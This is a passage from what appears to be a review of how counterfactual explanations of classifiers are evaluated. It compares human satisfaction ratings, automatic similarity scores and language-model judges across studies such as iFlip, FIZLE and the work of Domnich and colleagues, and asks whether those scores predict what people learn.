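| CGG | 0.38–0.70 | 36–53% | 2.67 |
| *iFlip* | 0.52–0.54 | 73–90% | 5.13 |

With all three language models, FIZLE's rewrites were more similar to the originals than *iFlip*'s were, but people were much less satisfied with them. One FIZLE rewrite turned a report about IBM's supercomputer into "IBM Claims Tennis Crown", and the classifier still labelled it science and technology.

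The ratings don't show that people dislike similarity itself. Most of FIZLE's rewrites failed to change the label, and raters may have marked them down for that, as they were instructed to. In one example from the instructions, a story about "international security" becomes one about "international sports security", and the correct score is given as 1 or 2 because the change was "too minor". The study had only three raters and ten stories, so it is best read as an illustration.

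Models and people can even disagree about whether a text has changed class. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had 90 native English speakers label texts that language models had rewritten to change their true class. *Truth or Twist?* compares the share of rewrites that succeeded by these people's labels with the share that succeeded by other models' labels. Even for the best models, the two shares differed by 22.78 percentage points on average. For film reviews rewritten by FIZLE, every model counted more changes of opinion than people did. People also disagreed with each other fairly often, which may account for part of the gap.

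### What satisfied people

Human ratings are easier to predict from other human ratings than from automatic scores. In *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, Domnich, Välja and colleagues (2024) asked 206 people to rate 30 written counterfactuals for satisfaction and seven other qualities. In one example, a 31-year-old woman would have to get a bachelor's degree to earn above the average. The researchers deliberately included good and bad examples, whose average satisfaction ratings ranged from 1.4 to 5.21 out of 6.

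*Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities*, a second analysis of these ratings, used a linear model to predict satisfaction from the seven other ratings. The model reached an $R^2$ of 0.72 on counterfactuals left out of training. Feasibility and trust were the strongest predictors. With the other ratings held constant, a rating one point higher on either was associated with a satisfaction rating about 0.36 points higher.

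This task is much easier than the one in the Bielefeld study. The same person gave all eight ratings for a counterfactual at once, so someone who liked it could score it highly on everything. Trust also meant believing that the suggested changes would bring about the desired outcome, which is close to the questionnaire's definition of satisfaction.

These definitions reward good advice more than accurate explanations of a classifier. If a classifier used people's place of birth to predict their income, a counterfactual that changed the birthplace would reveal this to an auditor, who would want to know. But raters would find the change impossible and probably unfair, and every counterfactual with a low fairness rating in this survey also had a low satisfaction rating. The trust question, in contrast, can produce high ratings for counterfactuals that people misunderstand. For example, someone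 who believes that buying an office plant will raise her salary would give a high trust rating to a counterfactual that suggests buying one.

### Language models as raters

Language models might supply ratings more cheaply than people. Domnich and colleagues had models predict whether people's average rating for each quality was low, medium or high. Without training on the ratings, GPT-4 was right up to 63% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. After training, the best model was right 85% of the time, or 81% for counterfactuals that were entirely new to it.

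The 81% comes from only six counterfactuals, and accuracy varied with the quality being rated. The model was always right about understandability, which varied little because the researchers had worded everything clearly. It was right about trust only half the time, no better than before training. Accuracy also varied when the researchers trained the model on one person's ratings at a time. It was about 90% for two people, 87% for a third and 66% for a fourth.

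*iFlip* also used three language models as judges. Like the human raters, the models gave the *iFlip* method the highest average satisfaction rating, 4.47 against about 3.1 for each older method. But their prompt included whether each rewrite had changed the classifier's answer, so they could have recognised the failures without judging the text.

Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs*, repeated a whole experiment comparing counterfactual and causal explanations, using seven language models in place of human participants. The two best models reproduced six of the nine statistical results from the human study. The models did best when predicting an app's output and worst when reporting how confident they were. Newer models may do better, but reproducing a published result is a weak test because, as Bombassei De Bona and colleagues acknowledge,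 the study could have been in the models' training data.

### Scores that might predict learning

A score that doesn't predict ratings could still predict what people learn. In Kuhl and colleagues' feeding game, players shown the closest diets ended up with larger packs than players shown diets from the data, but both groups rated the feedback about equally helpful. The ratings alone would have suggested that distance made no difference.

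Counterfactuals that are closer to the original do not always help people learn more. Learners did better with Chiquier and colleagues' altered images of black holes than with a rival method's, although the rival's were closer to the originals. Proximity might be useful for choosing between two diets but misleading for images.

Liedeker and colleagues didn't ask participants to predict how the classifier would label another mushroom, so their results can't show whether any of the seven scores predicts learning. A better test would show some groups close counterfactuals and others distant ones for the same mushrooms, collect their ratings, and then ask them to predict how the classifier would label new mushrooms. The result might not apply to recordings, where people may be unable to hear the difference between the original and a close counterfactual.
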